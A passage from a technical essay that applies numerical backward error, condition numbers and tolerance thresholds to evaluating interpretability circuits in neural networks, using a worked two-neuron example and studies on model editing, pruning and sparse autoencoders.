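Text raises another difficulty because it is made of discrete tokens, and a token such as "Mary" cannot be changed slightly. We can change the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any text. If we allow only real tokens, usually no input gives an exact match, so the backward error does not exist.

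Even in the small example, the network's output on the nearby input matches the circuit's, but its hidden activations do not. At the nearest match for A, the network computes 8 from h₁ = 3.75 and h₂ = 1.97, whereas the circuit computes it from h₁ = 4 alone. If we also require the hidden activations to match, the nearest input to A is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41, and the nearest to B is (0.5, 0.5), at 3.54. These distances are about eight times the earlier ones, and they are 45% and 98% of the lengths of the original inputs.

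### Changing the activations

If activations count as data, there is hardly anything to compute. Ablation already consists of running the network with some activations changed. Suppose that a layer's activation vector is a and the circuit uses â instead. The rest of the network, given â, produces the circuit's output exactly, so â − a is a change that works. With a sparse autoencoder, the change is the remainder e in the error node, with its sign reversed. Its size relative to the activation is

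‖e‖ / ‖a‖.

By this measure, each replacement layer in the chess-playing network had a typical backward error of up to about 30%. In the two-neuron network, setting h₂ to zero changes the activations from (4, 2) to (4, 0) on A and from (1, 5) to (1, 0) on B. These changes have sizes 2 and 5, which are 45% and 98% of the size of the original activations.

The remainder is the smallest change if the changed activations must equal â, but a much smaller change is enough if they only need to produce the right final output. On A, moving (4, 2) to about (3.75, 1.97), a distance of 0.248, is enough. On B the distance is 0.620. Both changes are almost entirely in h₁, the neuron that the circuit keeps, because the output is most sensitive to it. These distances are the backward errors of the output, but only the size of the remainder is relevant to the explanation.

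Researchers who train sparse autoencoders already report the larger number as the reconstruction error, and calling it a backward error does not make it more informative. It does not show how much the output changes, since a remainder of size 2 in h₂ changes the output by 0.5, whereas the same remainder in h₁ would change it by 4. The modified activations that the circuit fits exactly may also be a combination that no input produces, which is the "spoofing" that Li and Janson tried to reduce.

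### Changing the weights

The remaining option is to keep the input and look for a nearby network. Take one linear layer, z = Wh, and suppose that the circuit gives ẑ instead of z. We need a change with ΔW h = ẑ − Wh. Any such change has a size of at least ‖ẑ − Wh‖/‖h‖, and

ΔW = (ẑ − Wh)hᵀ / ‖h‖²

has exactly this size. It is the result of Rigal and Gaches for a fixed right-hand side. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the neuron it comes from, so the most active neurons absorb most of the correction, whether or not they belong to the circuit.

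In the two-neuron network the output weights are (2, 0.25). On A, where h = (4, 2), the smallest change that turns 8.5 into 8 is

−0.5 × (4, 2)/20 = (−0.1, −0.05),

which has size 0.112. The new weights are (1.9, 0.2), and 1.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 is indeed 8. The circuit fits this network exactly on A, but the network still uses h₂, with 80% of its old weight. The fit does not carry over to B, where the new network outputs 2.9 and the circuit outputs 2.

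Starting from B gives quite a different network. The smallest change is (−0.048, −0.240), of size 0.245, which leaves weights of about (1.952, 0.010). This almost deletes h₂, but only because h₂ is five times as active as h₁ on B.

| What may change | Smallest change on A | Smallest change on B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.175 | 0.439 |
| Hidden activations | 0.248 | 0.620 |
| Output weights | 0.112 | 0.245 |
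| Each of these, relative to its own length | 5.5% | 12.2% |

The relative errors for activations and weights agree because, as *What Is Backward Error?* points out, the formula for uᵀx is the same whether u or x changes. The relative error for the input also agrees, but only because this network's first layer just reflects and stretches the input.

Beuzeville and colleagues let the input and the weights of every layer change together, each number by at most the same percentage. They note that the exact answer for a classifier would require an optimal adversarial attack, so they use a linear approximation. For a network with one output it reduces to

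ε ≈ |ŷ − y| / Σ |θᵢ ∂y/∂θᵢ|,

where the sum runs over every weight and input θᵢ. On the two-neuron network this gives 1.9% for A and 5.1% for B. If only the output weights may change, the same rule gives 5.9% and 38%. A deep network has more places in which to hide a discrepancy, so backward errors of this kind are not comparable between networks of different depths.

### The same formula in model editing

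Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use nearly the same formula for a different purpose. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a fact stored in a language model, for instance so that the model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They treat the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k* is the average activation pattern at the end of the subject's name, taken over texts with random openings. An optimiser finds a value v* that leads the model to predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. ROME then sets

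ΔW = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C = KKᵀ, and the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. If we replace C with the identity matrix, this becomes the weight formula above, with k* for h and v* for ẑ.

Because of the matrix C, the "smallest" change in ROME is the one that least disturbs the layer's outputs on ordinary text, not the one with the smallest ΔW. Suppose A and B are the ordinary text for the two-neuron network, and we use ROME's formula to match the circuit on A. The change is about (−0.139, +0.028), which leaves the output on B exactly as it was. The new network fits the circuit perfectly on A and relies on h₂ more than the original did.

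ROME also shows how little an exact fit to one input proves. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited model produced the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, found that on another dataset the edits carried over to 97.9% of paraphrases in the language model GPT2-XL. So a single small change to one layer can produce almost any answer to a chosen prompt. Such a change can make the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, but this doesn't show that the original model had almost learned that. For the same reason, a small weight backward error on one prompt is weak evidence for a circuit.

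### Matching many inputs at once

The natural remedy is to require the changed network to match the circuit on several inputs. We put their activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H, and the gaps ẑ − Wh as the columns of R. The change must satisfy ΔW H = R. If the columns of H are independent, the smallest solution is

ΔW = R(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ.

For A and B together, with ΔW = (a, b), the conditions are

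4a + 2b = −0.5 and a + 5b = −1.25.

The only solution is a = 0 and b = −0.25, which is the deletion that defines the circuit. Its size is 0.25, or 12.4% of the length of the weights. Together, the two inputs rule out every network except the one in which h₂ has no effect, which neither input did alone.

The same happens with any circuit that sets neurons to zero just before a linear output layer. If D is the weight change that deletes those neurons' outgoing weights, the smallest weight change that makes the circuit fit exactly on a given set of inputs is the projection of D onto the space spanned by the activations those inputs produce. The projection is 45% as long as D for input A and 98% as long for input B. Once the activations span the whole space, D is the only change that works. That took two inputs here because the layer has two neurons. In GPT2-XL, where such a layer has 6,400 neurons,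 it would take at least 6,400 activation vectors.

The choice of inputs matters as well as their number. On (1, 1) the neuron h₂ is inactive and the circuit is already exact, so a test set of such inputs would give a backward error of zero. Something similar can happen with real circuits. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang (2026) examined several circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small. They agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring some omitted attention heads to one circuit raised its agreement on the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered it by only 0.41 percentage points on correct answers. A backward error computed only on prompts that the model answers correctly could easily miss what those heads do.

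For other kinds of circuits, there may be no exact solution when the weights must match the circuit on many inputs. Mean ablation is the simplest case. With h₂ fixed at 3.5, the weights that match the circuit on both A and B are about (2.146, 0.146). On (1, 1), where the activations are (2, 0), the circuit outputs 4.875 but these weights give 4.29, so no pair of weights fits all three inputs. An exact fit is possible if the layer's bias, a constant added to its output, can also change. Weights of (2, 0) and a bias of 0.875 reproduce the circuit on every input.

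Transcoders have no such simple fix. A transcoder computes a different nonlinear function from the layer it replaces, so changing the layer's output weights generally can't reproduce the transcoder's output once there are more independent conditions to meet than weights to adjust. When no change to the data gives the computed output exactly, *What Is Backward Error?* suggests a mixed error, which allows a small change to the output as well as to the data. Its example is the product of a column vector and a row vector, which always has rank 1, so its rows are all multiples of one another. Rounding usually destroys this pattern, and then no change to the two vectors can reproduce the rounded matrix.

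People who edit models face the same choice. Gupta and colleagues show that ROME and a later method, MEMIT, pursue the same goal. ROME demands an exact match for one fact, whereas MEMIT inserts many facts at once by minimising

λ‖ΔW K₀‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)K_E − V_E‖².

Here K₀ holds the keys to leave alone, and K_E and V_E hold the keys and values of the new facts. The first term penalises the change and the second penalises the remaining mismatch, with λ setting the balance, so this is in effect a mixed error. Gupta and colleagues also derive EMMET, an exact method for many facts that requires independent keys.

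Independent keys can still be nearly parallel, which makes the calculation unstable, so Gupta and colleagues add 0.1 to the diagonal of the matrix they invert. This stabilizes the calculation, but the match is no longer strictly exact. Keys in a GPT2-XL layer have only 6,400 dimensions, so they cannot all be independent at their largest batch size, 10,000 edits.

### Structured backward error

Testing on more inputs is one way to rule out irrelevant changes. Structured backward error is another, since it restricts the permitted changes from the start. Higham and Higham consider matrices whose entries depend on a list of parameters p, and define the structured backward error of y as

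μ(y) = min { ε : A[p + Δp]y = b + Δb, |Δp| ≤ εg, |Δb| ≤ εf },

where g and f set the scale of the change to each parameter and each entry of b. One of their examples is a Toeplitz matrix, in which every entry along a diagonal is the same. An approximate solution may exactly solve a nearby system without solving any nearby Toeplitz system, and then an ordinary backward error is too optimistic. Ahmad and Khatun (2025), in *Structured Backward Errors of Sparse Generalized Saddle Point Problems*, derive formulas for a family of block-shaped systems in which existing zeros must remain zero.

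Transformers have a similar structure, because a layer applies the same MLP weights at every position. A single change to those weights has to match the circuit on every token of a prompt, so a fifteen-token prompt can supply up to fifteen columns of H.

For a circuit, the obvious restriction is to let only the omitted connections change:

min { ‖ΔW‖ : (W + ΔW)h = ẑ on every test input, and ΔW = 0 on the circuit's connections }.

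In the two-neuron network, either A or B alone is now enough to determine the change, (0, −0.25), because the circuit omits only one connection. If a circuit omitted a thousand connections into one output, it would take a thousand independent inputs to determine the change completely.

Under the opposite restriction, only the circuit's own connection may change. A then requires its weight to fall by 0.125, and B requires it to fall by 1.25. No single change to the weight on h₁ can reproduce the loss of h₂ in both cases, so this structured backward error is infinite. Higham and Higham give similar examples for linear equations, where the structured error is infinite although the ordinary one is finite. Some restrictions do not increase the backward error. For example, requiring a symmetric matrix to stay symmetric leaves the error unchanged when the size of a matrix is its largest stretching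 factor.

Structured backward error is an awkward measure for circuits made by deleting weights. Once the permitted changes are narrow enough to represent the explanation, the error is just the size of the deleted weights, which we can calculate without running the network.

The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. If we multiply the weights going into h₂ by 10 and divide the weight coming out of it by 10, the network computes the same function. But the deletion shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025, and its share of the output weights falls from 12.4% to about 1.2%.

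This kind of rescaling doesn't change componentwise relative errors, which is one reason Higham and Higham favour them for linear systems. They don't help here because deleting a connection changes it by 100% whatever its size. ROME's measure is also unaffected by rescaling, because it multiplies each change by the activations. But if we compute it on the test inputs, the size of the deletion is √(0.5² + 1.25²) = 1.35, which is the two forward errors combined. Using other text as the reference avoids this circularity. The result measures how much the deletion would disturb the layer on ordinary inputs, and a researcher still has to decide how much disturbance is acceptable.

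## How small a backward error must be

Calling a circuit's backward error small requires a tolerance, a size below which the error counts as harmless. Numerical analysts usually base the tolerance on the uncertainty in the data.

### Uncertain data as an excuse for error

The fraction 17/12 is a fair approximation to the square root of 2. It is also the exact square root of 2 + 1/144, or about 2.007, as *A random walk through experimental mathematics* (2018) points out. Suppose a surveyor has measured the area of a square field as 2 square kilometres, give or take 1%, and someone wants the length of its side. The true area may well be 2 + 1/144 square kilometres, in which case the side is exactly 17/12 kilometres long. Using more digits of √2 would not make the estimate of the length more accurate.

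*What Is Backward Error?* says that an answer is generally as good as anyone can expect if its backward error is about the size of the uncertainty in the data. Sir Edward Bullard, who directed the National Physical Laboratory in the mid-1950s, made the point more bluntly to Wilkinson, as Hammarling reports in *An Introduction to the Quality of Computed Solutions*: "You have been solving these damn problems better than I can pose them."

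Another tolerance comes from the computer's number format. Higham (2020), in *What is Numerical Stability?*, counts a backward error as small if it is a modest multiple of the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that rounding to the format can cause. The unit roundoff is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. Storing the data generally introduces errors of this size before the calculation begins.

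The two standards can give different results. In his 2023 lectures, Fillion gives the example of adding 3 to 1.0 × 10⁸. If the large number is exact, the answer is 100,000,003. If it has only two significant figures, the right answer is still 1.0 × 10⁸, because the uncertainty is much larger than 3. Whether an error is small therefore depends on what we know about the data.

### Fillion's five steps

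Fillion sets out a procedure for deciding whether an approximate answer is good enough. The steps below apply it to x⁵ + x − 1 = 0, an equation from *Perturbation Theory* (Fillion and Corless, 2022) whose real root is 0.755 to three figures. Fillion and Corless approximate the root by inserting a parameter, giving x⁵ + εx − 1 = 0, expanding the root in powers of ε, and then setting ε to 1. Two terms of the series give 0.8, and three give 0.76. The figures in steps 2, 3 and 5 follow from their equation, and the 2% in step 4 is made up.

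1. Solve an easier problem in place of the real one. Here the easier problem is the series cut off after two or three terms.
2. Compute the residual. Substituting 0.8 into the equation leaves 0.128, and substituting 0.76 leaves 0.014.
3. Convert the residual into a change in the data. The value 0.8 is the exact root of x⁵ + x − 1.128 = 0, so the constant has changed by 12.8%. For 0.76 it has changed by 1.4%.
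4. Compare this change with the errors and uncertainty already in the model. If the constant came from a measurement that is good to 2%, then 0.76 passes and 0.8 fails.
5. Check the conditioning. A small change in the constant moves this root by only about 0.38 times as much, so the problem is well conditioned and 0.76 is satisfactory.

The fifth step catches cases like the two almost parallel lines, where a very inaccurate answer had a tiny backward error. *How good is your answer?* points out that the same can happen in root-finding.

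### Fillion and Moir's argument

Fillion and Moir (2018), in *Explanation and abstraction from a backward-error analytic perspective*, apply the same ideas to scientific explanation. They argue that backward error and conditioning give an objective criterion for deciding which models, in a class of neighbouring and possibly idealised ones, are just as good as the exact model. Fillion's lectures supply most of the steps for a reconstruction of the argument:

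1. Scientific models are not strictly true. They leave things out and their data contain errors, so the "exact" model is one of many neighbouring models that fit what we know.
2. An approximate solution of the exact model is an exact solution of one of its neighbours. The backward error measures how far away that neighbour is.
3. If the neighbour lies within the uncertainty, nothing we know favours the exact model over it. For all we know, the neighbour describes the real system exactly.
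4. If the problem is also well conditioned, models this close together agree about the behaviour we want to explain.
5. The simplified model therefore explains that behaviour as well as the exact one does, and the details it omits are irrelevant to the explanation.

Fillion calls a factor dominant if getting it wrong invalidates the model. Getting a non-dominant factor wrong leaves the model "selectively accurate", meaning right about the behaviour of interest but possibly wrong about other things. Circuit researchers want to claim something close to this about the components they leave out. Fillion and Moir also hold that abstraction is essential to explanation. That seems right for circuits, since a circuit that contained the whole network would have no error but would not explain anything.

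### No uncertainty in the weights

The first three steps of Fillion's procedure work on the two-neuron network, and on input A they give the backward error of 5.5% found earlier. But in the fourth step there is nothing to compare this error with, because the input is exactly (3, 1) and the omitted weight is exactly 0.25. The network is itself the system being studied, not a model of an imperfectly measured one, and anyone with the file can read every weight. The third premise of the argument fails because we know which of the two neighbours is real.

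This is the main objection to defending a circuit by its small backward error. Engineers had a similar complaint about calculators. According to HP's *Is Backward Error Analysis a Good Idea?*, part of the HP-15C manual, backward error analysis "may explain errors but not excuse them", and the calculator's designers had tried to remove the need for it wherever they could.

The objection does not affect the rest of the theory. Fillion and Corless define perturbation theory as the study of the effects of small disturbances, whatever their source, and *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) lists deliberate approximation as one source, along with rounding and uncertain data. The fourth premise can therefore still hold for a circuit. Backward error can also be useful without a tolerance. Hammarling quotes Wilkinson's 1986 view that the main purpose of rounding error analysis was insight,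 because finding out what made an algorithm unstable soon led to better ones. Similarly, a researcher can use backward errors to compare two circuits without deciding whether either is good enough.

Judging whether a backward error is small enough requires a tolerance, which could be based on the size of changes that leave a network's behaviour intact. If engineers routinely change a network by some amount and still treat it as the same network, a smaller backward error in a circuit explanation is arguably harmless too.

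### Rounding and pruning

Engineers often store weights in coarse number formats such as bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. It keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding to it changes a weight by at most about 0.4%. Deleting a weight changes it by 100%, so rounding this fine can't justify any deletion if we compare the changes weight by weight.

Rounding weights to a few evenly spaced levels can turn small weights into zero. Suppose we store the output weights of the two-neuron network, 2 and 0.25, using 15 levels between −2 and 2. The first weight stays the same and the second becomes 0.286, which raises the output on B by 5.5%. With only seven levels, 0.25 rounds to zero, so the rounded network is identical to the circuit. This doesn't justify the circuit, because the rounded network has the same 38% error on B. Rounding can supply a tolerance only if someone has checked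 that the rounded network still behaves properly, and here that check is the same as measuring the circuit's forward error.

Pruning is a closer comparison because it also deletes connections. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, removed half of the weights from four language models and tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on the original models still worked. They measure the size of the change by its "perturbation energy",

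ε² = E‖ΔW x‖²,

where x is the input to the layer and E is the average over text. Like the measure in ROME, this weighs a change to the weights by how much it disturbs the layer's output. They prove that an autoencoder's reconstruction error on a single input grows by at most (1 + L)‖ΔW x‖, where L is the largest factor by which the autoencoder can magnify a change in its input.

They compared three pruning methods. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda also accounts for the typical size of each weight's inputs, and SparseGPT is designed to minimise the perturbation energy directly. The table shows average scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Higher is better in every row.

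| Measure | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Variance explained | 87.6% | 77.8% | 85.1% | 82.8% |
| Removal of false associations | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Selectivity of interventions | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The KL score measures how closely the model's predictions match its original ones when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The third row tests whether deleting chosen features still removes a false association, such as one between gender and profession. The last row tests whether deleting the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone.

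Even magnitude pruning did little harm by the KL score, but it cut the last two scores by 57% and 79%, while Wanda cut them by 21% and 28%. A tolerance based on the KL score would therefore permit changes that stop many features from doing what researchers use them for.

Pruning half of the weights probably harmed the model too. When the pruning was spread evenly across layers, perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between) was 212 with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT, both high for a model of this kind. Gupte and colleagues also tried removing 25% and 40% of the weights, which damaged the features less, so lighter pruning may be a better basis for setting the tolerance.

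The results also count against measuring a change by the length of the weight vector. For a given number of deletions, magnitude pruning makes the smallest possible change by this measure, yet it did the most damage of the three methods. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve, deleting the smaller half changes them by about 27% of their length. Deleting h₂ from the two-neuron network changes its weights by less than half as much, 12.4%, but that doesn't show the circuit is safe. Perturbation energy ranked the methods better, but it didn't predict which layers would be damaged most. The middle layers were the most damaged even though the energy measured within them was the lowest, and Gupte and colleagues suspect that disturbances arriving from earlier layers were the cause.

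### Further training, new seeds and rewording

Further training can change the circuit behind a behaviour while leaving the behaviour intact. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained seven copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens of text. One copy had ordinary training, and the other six were trained under an attack that shifted the token embeddings to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. All seven chose the right name on 99.4–99.6% of the indirect object prompts, compared with 99.7% for the original model.

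By that test, the extra training changed almost nothing. Yet at one level of faithfulness, the circuit in the ordinary copy needed eight times as many connections as the circuit in the most robust copy. Under any tolerance large enough to cover both copies, they would count as the same network, although a good circuit explanation should distinguish them. Other behaviours changed too, with the score on the greater-than task at 0.671 for the ordinary copy and 0.442 for the most robust copy. A billion tokens is a lot of further training for such a small model, so light fine-tuning might change the circuits much less.

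Retraining from another random seed is even harder to use, because the same neurons can appear in a different order. Swapping h₁ and h₂ in the two-neuron network leaves its function unchanged but changes its output weights from (2, 0.25) to (0.25, 2). The size of this change is 123% of the weight vector's length, while deleting both weights is a change of only 100%. A tolerance based on such comparisons would therefore allow the empty circuit. Researchers would first have to match up the neurons and check that the new network had learned the behaviour. A network that Elimadi trained from scratch chose the right name only 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

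Rewording the prompt comes closest to the traditional justification, because the choice of wording creates some real uncertainty in the data. A researcher who explains how a model picks the right name is rarely interested in one exact sentence, and the wording was partly arbitrary. The nearest input to A that matches the circuit's output is about (2.86, 0.89). If that input were another wording of the same question, rewording would change the network's answer by as much as the circuit's error.

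A tolerance based on acceptable rewordings is hard to express as a distance. Acceptable rewordings are scattered points, and the input that reproduces the circuit's output will rarely be one of them. Swapping two names can also reverse the correct answer, even though it may be a smaller change than rewording the whole sentence. A more practical test would be to run the network on a list of rewordings and check whether the circuit's output falls within the range of the network's outputs.

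### Random noise and deliberate deletions

A network that withstands random rounding noise of a certain size may not withstand a deletion of the same size. If 100 connections each add 0.01 to an output, deleting them all lowers the output by 1. If we instead double or delete each weight at random, most of the effects cancel and the output typically moves by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The two changes are the same size, but deleting all the connections has ten times the effect. With 6,400 connections, one for each neuron in a GPT2-XL layer, it would have 80 times the effect.

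Rounding errors usually behave much like random noise. The connections in a mechanism tend to work together, so the effects of deleting them all cancel less than the effects of noise do. A test with random noise therefore can't justify deleting a particular mechanism. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* correctly says that sensitivity analysis applies whatever the source of a change, but this holds for bounds that cover every change of a given size, and noise tests cover only typical changes.

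Backward errors in the input need a worst-case comparison for the same reason, since the smallest matching change points in a carefully chosen direction. Elimadi's attacks provide a suitable comparison. In training, they could shift each token's embedding by at most 5–10% of the average embedding length. Under attack, the ordinary copy typically gave the correct next token about a fifth of its former probability, while the most robust copy still gave it about 70%. An input backward error of 5.5%, like the circuit's on A, therefore can't safely be assumed harmless in an ordinary language model.

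Deleting even a tiny entry can leave a matrix without an inverse. In an example from the HP manual, replacing an entry of 0.00002 with zero could do this, although the change affects the matrix's overall size by less than one unit in the tenth significant figure.

Fillion and Corless call a perturbation singular if it changes the character of the solutions, and one of their examples is εx² + x − 1 = 0. With ε = 0.01, the roots are about 0.99 and −101. If we delete the small first term, the only root is 1, and someone who checked only near 1 would miss the loss of the other root. The attention heads that Zhang restored to a circuit in GPT-2 small were similarly easy to overlook, because they mattered mostly on prompts that the model got wrong.

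### A threshold that decides the result

Without a justified tolerance, circuit researchers usually choose a round number. Elimadi shows how much can depend on this choice. Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections in both the ordinary copy of GPT-2 small and the most robust one by their estimated effect on the names task, and recorded how many were needed to reach each of five levels of faithfulness.

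| Required faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the ordinary copy seems to have the smaller circuit. The two copies tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust copy's circuit is four times smaller at 90% and eight times smaller at 95%. The area under the faithfulness curve favours the ordinary copy, by 0.87 to 0.60. The same measurements can therefore support three answers about which network has the simpler mechanism.

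Elimadi does not count anything below 85% faithfulness as a circuit. With that cutoff, the order never reverses, and a tie becomes an eightfold difference as the threshold rises. The tie may be partly an artefact, because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes. The advantage at high faithfulness looks more solid, since it also appeared in the other robust copies that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text. But the 85% cutoff is also a choice, and the ordinary copy's circuit at 95% contains about half of the network's connections, which is too many for it to be much of an explanation.

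A cut-off for backward error would have the same effect, because it also turns a gradual curve into a yes-or-no answer. Publishing the whole curve of error against circuit size avoids the problem. Researchers who need a single cut-off can at least choose it before they see the results.

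## Condition numbers: how much the network magnifies an error

A small backward error guarantees a small error in the output only if the network does not greatly magnify small changes. The condition number measures this magnification, so it can help separate a circuit's own error from the network's sensitivity.

### The formulas

For a function f at an input x, the absolute condition number is the largest value of ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ / ‖Δx‖ as Δx shrinks towards zero. If f is smooth, this is the size of its Jacobian, ‖J(x)‖. The relative condition number compares percentages instead. Higham's guide *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) gives it as

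cond(f, x) = ‖J(x)‖ ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

The relative condition number can be less than 1. For the natural logarithm it is 1/|log x|, so a 1% change in x near one million changes log x by only about 0.07%. It also grows without limit as the output approaches zero. A logit difference is near zero whenever the model gives the two answers nearly equal probability, and the absolute condition number is safer in that case.

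The condition number for solving linear equations with a matrix A is ‖A‖‖A⁻¹‖. *Condition number and matrices* (Diniz, 2017) proves that this equals ‖A‖ divided by the distance to the nearest matrix with no inverse. The two almost parallel lines have a condition number of 40,000, so a change of one part in 40,000 can make them exactly parallel.

All of these numbers are normwise, meaning that they treat a vector as a single length. A componentwise condition number measures each entry's change against that entry's own size. Samar and Shahkoor (2026), in *A note on condition numbers for generalized inverse C_A^‡*, set out both kinds, along with a mixed version that measures the input entry by entry and the output by its largest entry. For a single output y, the mixed and componentwise numbers are the same:

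Σ |xᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ| / |y|.

The two-neuron network has these values:

| Condition number | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, normwise | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Relative, normwise | 1.06 | 3.16 |
| Relative, componentwise | 1.00 | 3.15 |

The slopes are the same at both inputs, but the relative sensitivity at B is about three times that at A because of cancellation. The output is 6.75 + 1.75 = 8.5 at A and 6.75 − 3.5 = 3.25 at B. At B, a small percentage change in either term changes the output by a larger percentage.

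### From backward error to forward error

Suppose that Δx is the smallest change for which f(x + Δx) equals the circuit's output ŷ. If we move in a straight line from x to x + Δx, the slopes along the way add up to the whole change in the output:

ŷ − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tΔx) Δx dt.

Let L be the largest value of ‖J‖ on this line. The right-hand side is then no longer than L‖Δx‖. Dividing by ‖f(x)‖, and multiplying and dividing by ‖x‖, gives

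‖ŷ − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ (L‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖) × (‖Δx‖ / ‖x‖).

The left-hand side is the relative forward error, and the last factor is the relative backward error. If the Jacobian hardly changes along the line, L is close to ‖J(x)‖ and the middle factor is approximately the condition number. This gives the earlier rule of thumb that the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error.

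For the circuit that omits h₂, the rule gives 1.06 × 5.5% = 5.9% at A and 3.16 × 12.2% = 38.5% at B, using unrounded figures. These equal the forward errors exactly, because the smallest change keeps both neurons active throughout and points in the direction in which the output changes fastest.

The rule also explains why the circuit's forward error is 6.5 times as large on B as on A. The backward error is about 2.2 times as large on B, and the network is about 3 times as sensitive there, so most of the difference comes from the network's sensitivity rather than from the circuit.

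### When the worst case is misleading

The bound is much looser when we apply it to the ablation. Deleting h₂ at A changes the hidden activations by 2. The output layer can magnify a change by up to √(2² + 0.25²) = 2.02, so the normwise bound allows the output to change by 4.03, but it changes by only 0.5. At B the bound allows a change of 10.1, or 310% of the output, and the actual change is 1.25.

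The bound is eight times too large because it is calculated for a change in the most sensitive direction, which is almost entirely along h₁. Unlike the smallest matching change, the deletion does not point that way. A circuit that leaves out components with little influence will usually have an error in an insensitive direction, and a worst-case number does not account for this.

Numerical analysts have seen this problem in triangular systems, where each equation introduces one new unknown. Diniz shows that the expected squared size of the inverse of a certain random n × n triangular matrix is 2ⁿ − 1. For 100 equations, the inverse typically has size about 10¹⁵, yet computers generally solve triangular systems accurately. Componentwise condition numbers sometimes remove the discrepancy. A reader of *What Is a Condition Number?* asked about a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10⁻¹⁰, whose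 normwise condition number is 10¹⁰. Each unknown depends on only one equation, so a 1% change in any entry of the right-hand side changes one unknown by 1%. Higham replied that componentwise theory handles such cases.

It helps less with deletions, which always count as changes of 100%. At A, the componentwise condition number for the hidden activations is 1, so the bound allows a 100% change in the output, but the actual change is 5.9%.

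The gap between worst and typical cases is also large in real networks. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) divided the relative change in the output by the relative change in the input for 16,500 images and two older image classifiers. With adversarial changes, the ratio averaged 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, with maximums of 651 and 825. With random changes of the same size, the averages were below 2 and about 3. Larger ratios may be possible, because the adversarial figures are measurements, not upper bounds.

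The large number of dimensions helps explain the gap, because a random change is usually almost at right angles to the direction that affects the output most. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, a random change typically affects a single output about 1/28 as much as the worst change of the same size.

### Lipschitz bounds

The largest absolute condition number in a region is the function's Lipschitz constant on that region. It bounds how much the function can magnify an error between any two inputs there, but it may be infinite. The lecture notes *Backward error analysis* use the square root as an example. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 between 1 and 2 but infinite between 0 and 1, although its relative condition number is 1/2 at every positive input.

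Ordinary self-attention, the attention used in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. A tiny example is enough to show this. Suppose that three positions hold the numbers 0, u and −u. Each position i gives position j a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ), and outputs the weighted average of the three numbers. The first position's output is 0. If we raise its number by a small amount δ, its output becomes about

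δ(1 + 2u²)/3.

The magnification is 67 when u = 10 and 6,667 when u = 100. The change affects the weights, which multiply numbers that may be arbitrarily large. Transformers normalise activations before attention, which limits their size, but the worst case still grows with the square of that limit. Normalisation also divides by the size of the activation, so it strongly magnifies changes to very small activations.

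For a simple feedforward network, Maheshwari and colleagues bound the absolute magnification by the product of the layers' norms, ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖Wₙ‖. In the two-neuron network this gives √2 × 2.02 = 2.85, which is exact because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In other networks the bound can be very loose. If one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, the two together change nothing, but the bound is 100. A transformer has dozens of layers, and the same error rarely gets the worst-case magnification in all of them. The product of their norms is therefore unlikely to be small enough to settle whether a 30% error in an activation matters.

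### Are autoencoder errors unusually harmful?

If errors in some directions matter much more than others, the direction of a sparse autoencoder's error is as important as its size. In early 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, and Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological.

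Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the random points were a poor comparison. Gurnee had chosen them equally from all directions, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim added two baselines: the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the difference between two real activations from unrelated text.

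On about 2 million tokens, they confirmed that the reconstructions did more damage than noise spread equally over all directions. The new baselines also did much more damage than that noise. Their average KL divergence was generally closer to that of the reconstructions, and nearly the same at layer 6. The match varied considerably between layers, so the better baselines explain much of Gurnee's result but perhaps not all of it.

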